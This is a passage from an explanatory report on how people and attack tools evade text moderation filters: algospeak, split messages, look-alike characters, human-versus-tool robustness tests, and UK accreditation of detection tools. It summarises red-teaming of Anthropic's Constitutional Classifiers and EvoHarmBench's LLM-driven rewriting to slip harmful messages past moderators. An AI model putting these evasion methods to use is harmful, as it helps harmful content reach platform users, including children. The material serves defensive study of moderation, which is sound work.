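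The comparison is more favourable when edits are counted in words. "Tired jokes" remains two words however many letters the attacker replaces, so the median radius of two that CERT-ED reached on film reviews would cover the disguise, but it would not cover three disguised words. Splitting a word also takes more edits, because turning "jokes" into "j o k e s" replaces one word and adds four, making five edits in all. A radius of two words covers every possible replacement, including words that reverse the meaning of the review, which is one reason large word-level radii are hard to achieve for short texts.

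Normalisation can help with disguises that no realistic radius would cover. If a look-alike table turns all ten replaced letters of "tired jokes" back into the originals, the classifier receives the original text. But the team has to check how each preprocessing step affects the number of edits. A table that replaces one character with one other can't increase the edit distance, but NFKC can, because it turns the single character ﬃ into the three letters "ffi". One edit by the attacker may then become three in the normalised text, so a certificate for two edits in that text would not cover it.

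## How people alter their spelling to evade real filters

Attack tools and robustness proofs both start from one text and count the edits to it, but people who face a working filter can also write a different one. If the cinema's website holds back "dull plot and tired jokes", the visitor can misspell "dull", post the review in two halves, or complain about the plot without using that word. Evidence of what people do comes from chat recordings, old posts and interviews, each of which leaves out something different.

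### Trying again after a block

Roblox is an online gaming platform with nearly 144 million daily users, many of them children. Its filter checks each chat message before it appears and replaces the parts it flags with hash signs, so "dull plot" might appear as "#### plot". Senders evidently see the hash signs too, since some complain about the masking. They therefore learn at once which part of the message to change, whereas the greedy search described earlier needed six queries.

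Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, examined how users respond to moderation. Roblox doesn't let researchers download its chats, so the team recorded the chat window on public servers of four popular games, each with one setting for ages nine and over and another for 13 and over. A text recognition program extracted about 2.04 million messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked at least part of about 88,000 of these messages, or 4%, ranging from 3% in Adopt Me! to 6% in Berry Avenue RP. A small group of users sent most of the masked messages.

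Kaushik and Hasan looked for attempts at evasion by searching the transcripts for runs of hash signs. The recognition program often misread a hash sign as an H or a 4, so they scored each run by its length and characters, which helped to exclude laughter such as "HAHAHA". They ignored runs of one or two characters. They then selected users with at least seven masked messages, drawing from each game and from groups with different rates of masking, and read each user's messages to see what followed a mask. They stopped after reading 12,612 messages from 94 users, when further users had repeatedly revealed no new technique.

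They sorted the responses into six types. The examples in the table are invented and assume that a filter has masked the word "dull".

| Response | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | spreads a word or sentence over several messages | "du", then "ll" |
| Rewording | says the same thing in another order or form | "a dull plot" → "that plot is dull" |
| Altered spelling | adds or drops letters, inserts spaces, or spells by sound | "dul" |
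| Code word | uses a short form or substitute that the context explains | "what a D plot" |
| Look-alike substitution | replaces letters with similar digits or symbols | "du11" |
| Probing | tries several forms and watches which ones appear | "DLL", then "it starts with du" |

Splitting was the most common response among these users, but Kaushik and Hasan don't give a share for it or any other type. Shares would also be hard to define because the types overlap. For example, Kaushik and Hasan use the same exchange to illustrate both splitting and code words.

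Only altered spelling and look-alike substitution are clearly character-level attacks. A filter that judges each message on its own can miss a word split across messages even if every letter is correct, so Kaushik and Hasan recommend judging several consecutive messages together. Because this would take far more computing power, they suggest reserving it for users whose messages the filter has often masked. For misspellings, they recommend pattern matching against an updated list of slang, which they expect to be faster and cheaper than a language model. They didn't test either proposal.

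Some users retried because they wanted to insult another player or get contact details from a child. Others were trying to give their own name, which the filter had masked. Retrying after a mask therefore doesn't prove bad intent.

The recordings show only what remained after filtering, so Kaushik and Hasan couldn't see what the hash signs had replaced. They inferred from the context that a later message was another attempt to say the same thing. They also didn't compare how often the same users misspelt words before and after a mask. Young players make many ordinary mistakes, and the transcription added more. The team checked the transcription program against two hours of chat they had copied by hand. It recovered 92% of the messages, with an average similarity of 97% to the original text. Roughly one character in 40 was wrong, which is enough to make many correctly spelt messages look misspelt.

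Another processing step may have removed some of the retries that matter most for character-level attacks. The same message appears in many frames of a video, so the program deleted texts that were more than 85% similar to another. Suppose a filter masks one word of a 40-character review, leaving "the film has a #### plot and tired jokes", and the sender tries again with "the film has a dlul plot and tired jokes". The two versions share 36 of their 40 characters, so they are 90% similar by the measure that Kaushik and Hasan used to check the transcription. If they used the same measure to remove duplicates, the program could have deleted the second attempt. A word sent in pieces would probably have stayed in the data, which may partly explain why splitting seems more common than misspelling.

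### Spellings that other people have to know

In 2012, after press reports about posts that encouraged eating disorders, Instagram stopped returning results for searches on several hashtags and put warnings on others. If a ban covers only an exact string of characters, users can escape it with one edit. For example, if Instagram banned only #filmclub, #filmclubb would still work. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes users doing this, in one case by doubling the last letter of a tag.

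In *Thyghgapp* (2016), named after one of the misspelt tags, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues studied these communities using 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014. Georgia Tech's own account of the work, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), reports that the result was more content for users to view and engage with. Posts under the variant tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the larger community of people with eating disorders.

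The bans may not have caused this difference. People who find a new tag are probably more committed than those who give up when a search returns nothing, so their posts might have been darker even without a ban. Chancellor suggested keeping the tags searchable but adding links on the results page to organisations that offer help. She also suggested having the search box offer terms related to recovery.

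*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) suggests that moderation can still help. It compares discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok. Users sought support in similar ways on all three, but weaker moderation, as on Twitter/X, allowed toxic groups to form and amplify pro-anorexia posts. This is compatible with the Instagram result, because banning particular words can fail even if moderation as a whole does some good.

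Users who want an audience can alter a tag only so far, because people won't search for a misspelling they don't know. Copying a variant already in use is easier and takes no trial and error. Some TikTok creators likewise say they learned which subjects needed a disguise by watching other creators, and many of the disguises were ones they had seen on the platform.

Copying a spelling that others already use also helps keep it short of the point, described by Fillies and colleagues, where most readers no longer understand it. But the platform can easily notice a variant that thousands of people use and add it to a blocklist, so users who want a large audience can't keep their spelling secret for long.

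### Permitted subjects in disguise

Many people who use algospeak post nothing harmful. In June and July 2022, 19 TikTok creators explained in interviews why they disguised words. Most lived in the United States, and they had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. Their subjects included sex education, sexual assault, gay and transgender life, racism, books and comedy. They said they mainly wanted to stop TikTok from removing or hiding videos that broke none of its rules. One creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed a video as harassment because it contained the word "harassment". Such videos stayed online when the word was partly disguised.

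The creators based their beliefs about the filter largely on trial and error. Most thought it searched for particular words in captions, hashtags and on-screen text, so they altered written words more often than spoken ones. Some believed it also analysed the audio, and one whispered sensitive words for that reason. The creators described the filter's decisions as random, often wrong, insensitive to context and biased against marginalised groups.

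The creators could not check most of these beliefs, and one called them speculation. Another discussed abortion rights openly and was surprised that others thought they had to disguise the word. Some of the disguises may therefore have been unnecessary. A disguised video that stays online looks like a success even if TikTok would have allowed the plain version.

One creator said TikTok hid a video about gay and transgender issues ten times, then showed it normally on the eleventh attempt, after heavy use of algospeak. The account shows how persistent a person can be, but it doesn't establish that algospeak made the difference, because the creator could see only how many people the video reached, not what the filter had decided.

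The interviews can't show how common such behaviour is. The interviewers searched TikTok for 70 known algospeak terms, wrote to 198 creators whose videos contained them, and spoke to the 19 who agreed. This search could not find creators who never disguise words or videos that TikTok had already removed.

Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist who studies the language of social media, said in an interview with the University of Illinois that she had found TikTok sometimes deletes or suppresses posts that mention suicide, race, gender or sexuality. She said this disproportionately affects users who are already marginalised, and she calls their response "linguistic self-censorship".

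Some of the disguised texts a filter receives are harmful and others are harmless. Suppose a cinema's filter holds back the friendly review "never a dull moment" because it contains "dull". A regular visitor may learn to write "never a du11 moment" instead. If the operator later collects disguised reviews for training, people need to label each one by its meaning, or the classifier may learn to treat any disguise as a bad sign.

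The operator's test set should also include disguised texts that are harmless. Reducing false alarms on plain text may also help, because harmless users would have one less reason to disguise their words. The remaining disguised texts would then be more likely to be harmful, so the filter could give more weight to the disguise.

### Leaving spelling behind

Several TikTok creators said that replacing letters with digits or symbols worked for a while and then stopped. Daniel Klug, who co-wrote one of the first academic studies of algospeak, likewise says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that people move on to other codes, images or gestures once TikTok has learnt a new spelling.

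The creators thought that entirely new terms lasted longer than altered words. Examples are "clock app" for TikTok and "panini" for the pandemic. Both consist of correctly spelt words, so a spelling corrector or a look-alike table would leave them unchanged, and only the context shows what they mean. But the creators said that TikTok began to recognise a new term when it became popular outside the group that had coined it.

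One creator judged algospeak to be 90% effective, based on an impression rather than a count. The search for interview partners provides limited independent evidence. Three of the 70 terms led to a reminder of the rules or a crisis helpline instead of a list of videos, so TikTok's search function clearly recognised those three. However, 3 out of 70 is not a detection rate, because the filter that checks uploads may use a different list.

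Some creators used emoji, gestures or mimed speech instead of words. Others added a caption to keep the filter from classifying a harmless picture as forbidden, much as early spammers added innocent words to their messages.

By 2018, some users in the eating disorder communities were avoiding hashtags and other textual clues to what their posts were about, according to *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*. A text filter has little to classify in such a post, however well it handles misspellings. The posts also reached fewer people, because nobody could find them through hashtags.

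Roblox users also tried to take conversations to other platforms, where the rules may be looser. Kaushik and Hasan had a language model search the transcripts for unsafe conversations. It flagged 40 for attempts to move elsewhere, and human reviewers confirmed 37. Many of these exchanges read like ordinary talk about videos and accounts, with no disguise. When the filter masked the name of another platform, one user tried an abbreviation, complained about the masking, and then described how the name begins and ends.

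People who send spam or phishing messages have even less reason to rely on altered spelling, because they can write a new message whenever an old one fails. The many unfamiliar phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues found fit this explanation. Altered spelling is probably more important to people who want to insult a particular player or reach a community that searches for a particular tag, because they have less freedom to change their wording.

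Some evidence suggests that people start with misspellings, go on to new words and end with images or another platform. The TikTok creators remember roughly this order, and the Instagram tags fit it. But the interviews rely on memory, and the Roblox recordings are too short to show habits changing over months. Roblox users also combined splitting and code words within a single exchange, so at least some people have several methods ready from the start.

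### Evasion that leaves no record

A harmful message that gets past a filter looks like a harmless one in the platform's records unless somebody reports it, so finding such messages by reading is slow. In the earlier example of a platform with 10,000 messages, the filter let 9,811 through, and ten of those were harmful. Someone who read 1,000 of the 9,811 at random would expect to find one harmful message. Collecting 100 for a study would mean reading about 98,000 messages, and some of the 100 would be messages with unaltered spelling that the filter had missed.

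Unsafe content was much easier to find on Roblox. Kaushik and Hasan drew 2,000 random blocks of 50 messages, and two people judged 287 of the 1,967 English blocks, or 15%, to be unsafe. This figure includes messages in ordinary spelling, so it doesn't show how much unsafe content got through because it was disguised.

A language model can narrow the search, but it makes mistakes. Kaushik and Hasan tried four models and chose the one with the best balance of errors. It found 71% of the unsafe blocks, but only 32% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. If a model also misses disguised messages more often than plain ones, a study that relies on it will underestimate how common evasion is.

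Researchers can also look for people whose evasion has failed at least once, or for disguises that are already known, but both methods bias their samples. Kaushik and Hasan studied users with at least seven masked messages, so a user who got every message through would not be in the sample. A search for misspellings of banned tags can't find a group that has switched to an unrelated word. The TikTok interviews began with terms that journalists and users had already written about. The most successful evaders are likely missing from all three datasets, and the best methods in use may be better than any these studies describe.

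Platforms could learn more than outside researchers because they can keep both the original message and the masked version. A platform could compare each masked message's original text with the same user's next few messages. A small edit distance would suggest a misspelling, while a large one would suggest rewording or a change of subject. Comparing these messages with what the user wrote before the first mask would show how much of the unusual spelling is habit. These records would contain private conversations, which on Roblox are often between children, so the platform would have to restrict access to them and delete them after the analysis.

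## Whether measured accuracy drops predict human evasion

People who face a working filter split words, copy spellings from one another or change the wording, while a character-level tool changes letters in a fixed text. Operators still base decisions on tool results. An operator choosing between two filters needs to know which one people will evade less, one deciding how many moderators to hire needs to know how often people will succeed, and one repairing a filter needs to know what kind of change people will make. A tool can predict one of these accurately and the others badly. For example, if people got past every filter exactly half as often as the tool did, the tool would rank the filters correctly, but its success rates would be double the human rates.

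### Spellings taken from real comments

A test comes closer to human behaviour if it uses spellings that people have written. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected more than 600,000 of them from 18 million sentences, including tweets, Reddit comments, search queries and news comments. Their program, ANTHRO, groups words by sound using an extended version of Soundex, an old method for matching surnames. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO also recognises symbols that stand for letters, and in the experiments it kept the first two letters of each word. It treats two words as variants if they have the same code and are no more than one edit apart. Its variants of "hilarious" include "Hi-Larious".

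To attack a classifier, ANTHRO ranks the words of a text by their influence, as TextBugger does, and replaces them with collected variants until the label changes. People supplied the spellings, but a program that sees the classifier's scores chooses among them. The collection also includes accidental misspellings and false matches. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) points out that ANTHRO would treat "maim" and "mam" as variants of the same word. Nobody knows how many of the 600,000 spellings were attempts to get past a filter.

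ANTHRO's collected spellings are easier to read than TextBugger's. Le and colleagues showed people pairs of altered comments, one from each program, and asked which preserved the meaning better and which a person had more likely written. The raters found "faiilure" more intelligible than "faioure", for example. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means everyone prefers ANTHRO, crowd workers averaged 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for seeming human-written. Professional annotators averaged 0.75 and 0.70. Each average rests on only about 50 judgements, but all four are statistically significantly above 0.5.

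### Which filter people will evade less

Le and colleagues attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on three collections of abusive comments. They then added three normalisation steps, which remove accents, replace look-alike characters and correct spelling with the program NeuSpell. The table gives the average attack success rate across the three collections.

| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT, normalised text | RoBERTa, normalised text |
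|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 44% | 2% | 2% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 79% | 69% | 64% |
| ANTHRO | 75% | 85% | 63% | 84% |

An operator who tested with DeepWordBug or TextBugger would probably choose RoBERTa, or see little difference between it and BERT. With human-written variants, BERT was more robust on all three collections, with or without normalisation. Le and colleagues attribute this to capital letters, which people use inside words for emphasis. ANTHRO was the only attack that did the same. Their version of BERT ignores capitalisation, while RoBERTa treats "dull" and "duLL" as different strings. Lowercasing all text might remove much of RoBERTa's disadvantage, but they report no such test.

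A fourth attack, VIPER, replaces letters with accented ones. It succeeded nearly every time against RoBERTa and in about 7% of attempts against BERT, which is the same ranking as ANTHRO gives. The ranking is correct, but VIPER produces it because this version of BERT removes accents automatically, not because of capital letters. If the operator removes accents before passing text to RoBERTa, VIPER's success rate falls to between 5% and 17%, yet RoBERTa is still weaker than BERT against human-written variants.

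Performance on ordinary spelling is also a poor guide to performance against human evasion. Ye and colleagues took toxic comments from a public collection and replaced one influential word in each with a variant that ANTHRO had collected. Crowd workers then rejected variants that seemed unlikely, leaving 1,339 pairs of sentences. At a threshold of 50%, RoBERTa detected the most unaltered comments (91.5%) and Perspective the fewest (81.4%). Perspective detected the most altered comments (67.2%), followed by BERT (55.7%) and then RoBERTa. Perspective's lead may be partly due to the design, since a BERT model had selected the words to alter. The test set also contains no harmless texts, so it can't be used to compare the classifiers' false positive rates at that threshold.

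The ranking can also depend on the subject of the messages. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen language models as moderators, using Chinese messages that had got past the moderation of real platforms. Another language model rewrote the messages over twelve rounds, adapting to each moderator's decisions. A rewrite counted as a success if the moderator allowed it and a language model judged that the harmful meaning was still recognisable. Overall, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally vulnerable, with success rates of 73.1% and 73.0%. But GPT-5.5 was more vulnerable on gambling and fraud (97.7%, compared with 71.2% for Gemini), and Gemini was more vulnerable on pornographic content (94.3%, compared with 78.9% for GPT-5.5). A platform that faces mainly one kind of abuse would miss this difference if it compared only the overall scores.

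Machine translation research has compared artificial typing errors with real ones, though the people who made the real errors weren't trying to evade anything. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested three systems on Czech talks. In one version of the talks, a program replaced a letter in every word with its neighbour on the keyboard. In another, it inserted misspellings from essays by Czech learners. The figures are BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale up to 100.

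| System | Unaltered text | Keyboard typos | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 26.0 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| char2char | 25.7 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Nematus | 29.7 | 1.4 | 11.9 |

The three systems ranked in the reverse order under keyboard typos compared with real errors. The reversal exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of error, because Nematus started with a higher score and lost the most points under both. On German talks, the order was the same for both.

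A tool ranks two filters correctly if it tests the weakness that differs between them. DeepWordBug and TextBugger missed the difference in how BERT and RoBERTa handle capitals, so more test texts would not have corrected their ranking of the two models. Agreement between attacks that make very different edits is therefore better evidence for a ranking than a gap of a few points on one attack.

### How often people will succeed

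The most direct comparison of people and programs is *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). The team asked 43 crowd workers to change the label that a RoBERTa classifier gave to film reviews. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Four programs attacked the same 170 reviews. Other people then judged whether the versions that changed the label still had their original sentiment. The fourth column is the product of the second and third, and is approximate because the team left out reviews that readers rated exactly neutral.

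| Attacker | Label changed | Successes that kept their sentiment | Valid success rate | Mean queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| BAE | 43% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

BAE and the genetic algorithm would have predicted the workers' valid success rate fairly well, but TextFooler's rate was more than three times as high. A tester could not have known from the programs' results alone which ones would predict the workers' rate. The match with BAE may also be a coincidence, since BAE used about 27 times as many queries as the workers did.

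The workers had advantages that a visitor to the cinema's website lacks. They saw the classifier's score after every change, and the interface highlighted the most influential words. Calculating that influence takes about one query per word, and Mozes and colleagues did not count these queries, so 11 is too low a measure of the information people needed. On the other hand, the workers received the same payment whether or not they succeeded. Language researchers who tried the same task did even worse than the crowd workers.

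Tool results can overstate the danger because tools can make many queries and use the classifier's scores. Few people would try 515 versions of a review. Le and colleagues tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments, of which it recognised 95%. When they replaced a quarter of the words with randomly chosen human-written variants, it recognised 90%, and when they replaced half, 82%. An attack that used the scores to choose among ANTHRO's and TextBugger's edits reduced the figure to 12%. Le and colleagues call this measure precision, but precision is always 100% on a set of only toxic comments, so the figures are probably detection rates. Detection therefore fell by either 13 points or 83, depending mainly on whether a program searched for the edits. Unreadable output also inflates a tool's success rate. In the earlier example, readers rejected 108 of 270 apparent successes.

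A program also spends no effort on an edit, while a person may decide that another attempt isn't worth the trouble. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, include this cost in a simulated spammer. The spammer looks for the message x that minimises

f(x) + c(x, x₀),

where f is the filter's score, c is the cost of changing the original message x₀ into x, and a negative score means that the filter lets the message through. If the best version would still be blocked, the spammer sends the original. Raising the cost simulates people who give up sooner. To predict a real success rate this way, a tester would first have to estimate the cost from how people behave.

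Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports automated and human tests of one design, which screens both users' messages to the language model Claude and its answers. The automated test used 10,000 machine-generated prompts designed to obtain forbidden answers. These prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

The first human test used an earlier prototype, which refused too many harmless requests. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for such a method, but nobody found one. In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions, in more than 300,000 chats. Four people got through all eight, all in the last two days, and Anthropic accepted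 one of their methods as universal.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. The 4.4% is a share of prepared prompts, while the human tests measured whether anybody could solve a whole series of tasks with unlimited attempts. The automated figure could not be used to predict when the first person would succeed, and a human test that ended after five days would have found no complete success. The demonstration was also easier for attackers than a real attack would be, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer counted, and Anthropic neither investigated persistent participants nor updated the classifiers during the week.

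### What people will change

Le and colleagues checked how many of the spellings that attack programs generate also occur in real comments. They generated variants of five common offensive words and counted those that at least 50 people had used on Reddit. None of DeepWordBug's 31 variants met this threshold, compared with 126 of TextBugger's 244 (52%) and 266 of ANTHRO's 323 (82%). For a list of about 3,000 offensive words and a collection of 34 million news comments, the shares were 0.3% for DeepWordBug, 7% for TextBugger and 56% for ANTHRO.

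ANTHRO had an advantage because it takes its variants from similar sites. A spelling may also be missing from the comments because moderators removed it or nobody has needed it yet. But the low figures for the other programs show that much of what they test is unlike what people have written so far.

Part of the difference is that people spell by sound. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 real errors from their German data and found that 34% followed pronunciation, such as "trozdem" for "trotzdem" ("nevertheless"). Another 32% omitted letters. Their artificial errors swapped letters, scrambled them or replaced them with neighbours on the keyboard, so they covered neither of the two most common types.

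Belinkov and Bisk trained a French translation system on text with artificial keyboard typos. Its score on such typos rose from 8.3 to 38.9, while its score on real errors went from 17.4 to 16.9. The German and Czech systems showed the same pattern. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) later reported that training on artificial errors made translation significantly more robust when the text contained many real misspellings. Improvement on artificial errors can therefore carry over to real ones, but a team that repairs a filter with the help of a tool can't assume that it will.

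The spelling corrector NeuSpell gave an intermediate result. After accents and look-alike characters were dealt with, TextBugger and ANTHRO both had an average success rate of 81%. Adding NeuSpell lowered TextBugger's rate to 66% and ANTHRO's to 74%, so it helped about half as much against human-written variants. NeuSpell seems particularly weak against repeated letters. In the test by Ye and colleagues, it restored 55% of the words with missing letters but only 29% of those with repeated ones, such as "countrrry".

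All these comparisons concern the spelling of single words. Among the Roblox users studied, the most common response to masking was to split a word or sentence over several messages. The success rate of a tool that edits one message at a time cannot predict this tactic.

### Repeated attempts and shared tricks

Tool results can also be too low, especially if they count one attempt per text. In the earlier example of random typos, a 5% chance per attempt became 64% over 20 attempts. In general, if each attempt has the same probability q of succeeding, independently of the others, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

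1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The table compares a filter that lets through 5% of attempts with one that lets through 10%.

| Attempts | Filter A, 5% per attempt | Filter B, 10% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% |
| 60 | 95% | 99.8% |

Filter A is twice as good against people who try once, but someone who tries 60 times will almost certainly get past either filter. An operator can therefore learn little about persistent users from a tool that ranks the filters correctly.

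*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) measured the effect of retries on several moderation systems. Its visual attack evaded them up to 83% of the time with one attempt and 100% with three, while people could still recognise 92% and 86% of the altered texts, respectively. If the attempts were independent, three would raise the evasion rate from 83% to 99.5%, which is close to the measured 100%. These are the attack's best results, and an average over all systems and types of text would be lower.

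Real attempts are rarely independent. Some texts are much harder to disguise than others, so the formula overestimates how many get through. If half of the reviews have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half have no chance, the average is still 5%, but only 44% of reviews get through within 20 attempts. Repeating the same kind of edit has a similar effect, because a filter that detects one swapped letter may detect the next.

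Learning, by contrast, raises a visitor's chance of evading the filter. If the chance rises from 5% on the first attempt to 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% on the next four, the probability of at least one success in five attempts is 56%. Without learning, it would be 23%.

Account penalties reduce n. If the cinema closes an account after three blocked reviews, the visitor's chance falls from 64% to 14%. With seven accounts the visitor has 21 attempts and the chance is back up to 66%, so the penalty only works if new accounts are hard to get. The researchers who tested Twitch's AutoMod went through about 30. A site may also close accounts less predictably. If each blocked attempt leads to a permanent ban with probability b, and the visitor otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventually succeeding is

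q / (q + b(1 − q)).

For q = 5%, this gives 34% if one in ten blocked attempts leads to a ban and 15% if three in ten do.

The formula treats each person separately, but people copy disguises that work. Once one person finds a spelling that gets through, the next may succeed on the first attempt. Jian and colleagues simulated this by searching for rewriting strategies that worked on whole groups of similar messages. After twelve rounds, an average of 80.3% of the rewritten messages got past the seven largest models and remained recognisably harmful. Some of the rewrites also got past moderators that weren't used in the search. The original messages were already disguised well enough to have passed a platform's filter, so the 80.3% doesn't measure the effect of the rounds alone. The rewriting model may also produce rewrites that people would not.

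Operators can also collect spellings that get past filters and train on them. Le and colleagues trained BERT on human-written spelling variants from a separate collection of news comments, and ANTHRO's average success rate against it fell from 75% to 35%. This suggests that people on different sites use many of the same spellings.

Tools that only alter existing text also don't account for people who write new text. In a study by Mozes and colleagues, crowd workers practised for the main task by writing their own reviews to mislead the classifier, and 80% of these reviews succeeded. In the main task, they could only replace single words in an existing review and had to preserve its meaning and grammar, and 49% of their attempts succeeded. The team didn't analyse the practice reviews further, so the two figures aren't fully comparable, but freedom of wording probably accounts for much of the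 difference.

### A study that could test the predictions

No published study appears to compare tool scores with later human evasion across several deployed filters. Le and colleagues used people's spellings but no human attackers. Mozes and colleagues and Anthropic each had people attack only one system. The field studies of Roblox, Instagram and TikTok don't include tool scores for the filters people tried to evade.

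Filters change, so old scores can't simply be combined with new observations. Ye and colleagues resubmitted four altered comments from earlier publications to Perspective. The alterations had originally lowered the toxicity scores to between 7% and 27%, but in 2022 the same altered comments scored between 55% and 88%. A study would therefore have to keep the filters unchanged, or record every update, while testing both attack tools and people against them.

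The study could begin with eight filters of different types, such as a word list, a BERT classifier with and without normalisation, a model that reads bytes, a guard model and a large language model with a moderation prompt. The team would set all eight to the same false positive rate on the same harmless texts. Negative film reviews could stand in for harmful messages, so nobody has to write abuse. People may disguise insults differently from film reviews, so a smaller follow-up would need real abuse and closer supervision.

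Before anyone attacks the filters, the team would run the attack tools and publicly register the results, along with the expected ranking, success rates and kinds of change. It would also register the same kinds of predictions based on two simpler measures, the filters' detection rates on unaltered texts and their results on human-written variants. If the detection rate on unaltered texts predicts human evasion as well as an attack tool does, the tool has added nothing to the prediction.

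The team would then assign 80 people at random to each filter and give each of them ten reviews. Half could change only the spelling, and the other half could write anything. Everyone would see only whether the filter published or blocked a review, and have up to 20 attempts. They would earn money for each review that got through if independent readers still understood it as negative. Some accounts would close after three blocked attempts, to measure the effect of penalties.

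Each half would produce 400 results per filter, but the ten results from each person aren't independent. If their correlation is 0.1, the 400 results contain about as much information as 210 independent ones. For a success rate of 30%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 36%, which is precise enough to detect only large differences between filters.

To compare the rankings, the team could use Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a filter's position in the tool's ranking and its position in the human one, the correlation for k filters is

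1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1)).

The rank correlation equals 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the filters that the tool ranks from first to eighth rank second, first, fourth, third, fifth, eighth, sixth and seventh when people try to evade them. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 10, so the correlation is 0.88. With eight filters, unrelated rankings would reach 0.65 less than 5% of the time. With only four, unrelated rankings would agree perfectly once in 24 cases.

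Success rates are simpler to compare. If the tool gets past a filter in 60% of cases and people do in 28%, the prediction was 32 percentage points too high. If the error is similar for every filter, operators can correct for it.

The team would compare the kinds of change by adding up the differences between the predicted and observed shares and halving the total. Suppose 70% of the tool's successes are misspellings and 30% are look-alikes, while 30% of people's successes are misspellings, 10% are look-alikes and 60% are rewording. The differences are 40, 20 and 60 points, and half their total is 60, so 60% of the predicted successes would have to change category to match what people did.

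Paid participants may not behave like users who care about their message, so the last part would take place on real platforms. Users differ between platforms, so it is hard to compare two filters from their logs alone. An operator already choosing between two acceptable filters could assign users to them at random. Reviewers would read a random sample of the messages each filter allowed, with a larger sample from those sent shortly after a block, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. If ten platforms each compared a different pair of filters, the team could count how often the tool had correctly predicted which filter people evaded less. Guessing would produce nine or ten correct predictions only about 1% of the time. The team would repeat the count after several months, when users have had time to share ways to evade the filters.

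## Accrediting a filter before it is used

An authority that accredits a filter before it is used cannot watch how people try to evade it in use, so it has to rely on documents, tests or both. The United Kingdom has chosen to audit documents for tools that detect terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). Developers submit the results of their own tests as part of the evidence. Ofcom, the communications regulator that advised on the scheme, knows of no other regulator that has tried to accredit such tools.

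Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can send a social media or search service a Technology Notice that requires it to use an accredited tool. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) explains that a notice about terrorism covers only public content, while one about child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) can also cover private messages. A notice's requirements can apply for up to 36 months, according to Ofcom's *Legal framework, impact assessment and glossary*.

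Ofcom published its advice, including draft standards, on 8 May 2026. The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for the final text, which the government published on 4 September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). The wording and pass marks below come from Ofcom's draft, so applicants should check them against the published standards.

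Many of these tools look for images, often by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with a database of known material. The scheme also covers text, and a classifier that looks for grooming messages or terrorist propaganda can face the same character-level attacks as any other content filter. The draft defines adversarial attacks to include evasion attacks and small changes to the input.

Developers apply voluntarily, and each accreditation covers one product. The company Cyacomb suggested accrediting a whole kind of technology at once, but Ofcom rejected this because the standards are meant to show that a particular developer has checked its tool's accuracy. Ofcom also rejected a proposal from the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child abuse images online, to make accreditation a recognised quality mark like the British Kitemark. Accreditation means only that Ofcom may consider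 the tool for a notice. Ofcom must still decide whether a notice is necessary and proportionate for the particular service, obtain an expert's report and give the service a chance to object.

In May 2026, Ofcom had not decided whether to accredit tools itself or appoint someone else to do it. No accreditor or accredited tool appears to have been announced by early October. Any accredited tool should eventually appear in the annual report that Ofcom must publish on these powers. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that Ofcom is considering directing certain services to use specific technologies against illegal content, and plans to consult on this in 2027.

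### How the audit works

The developer answers a list of questions and supports each answer with documents. The draft has 16 objectives, grouped under four principles:

| Principle | Objectives | What they cover | Weight in the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Performance | 4 | test results, quality of the data, consistency, comparison with human judgement | 30% |
| Fairness | 3 | bias, data processing, whether people can understand the decisions | 30% |
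| Robustness | 5 | secure development, performance over time, recovery from failures, reliable operation, threats | 30% |
| Maintainability | 4 | updates, quality assurance, data storage, customer feedback | 10% |

The assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or appears misleading or inaccurate. There are no grades in between. The score for an objective is

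100 × (sum of the grades) / (5 × number of questions).

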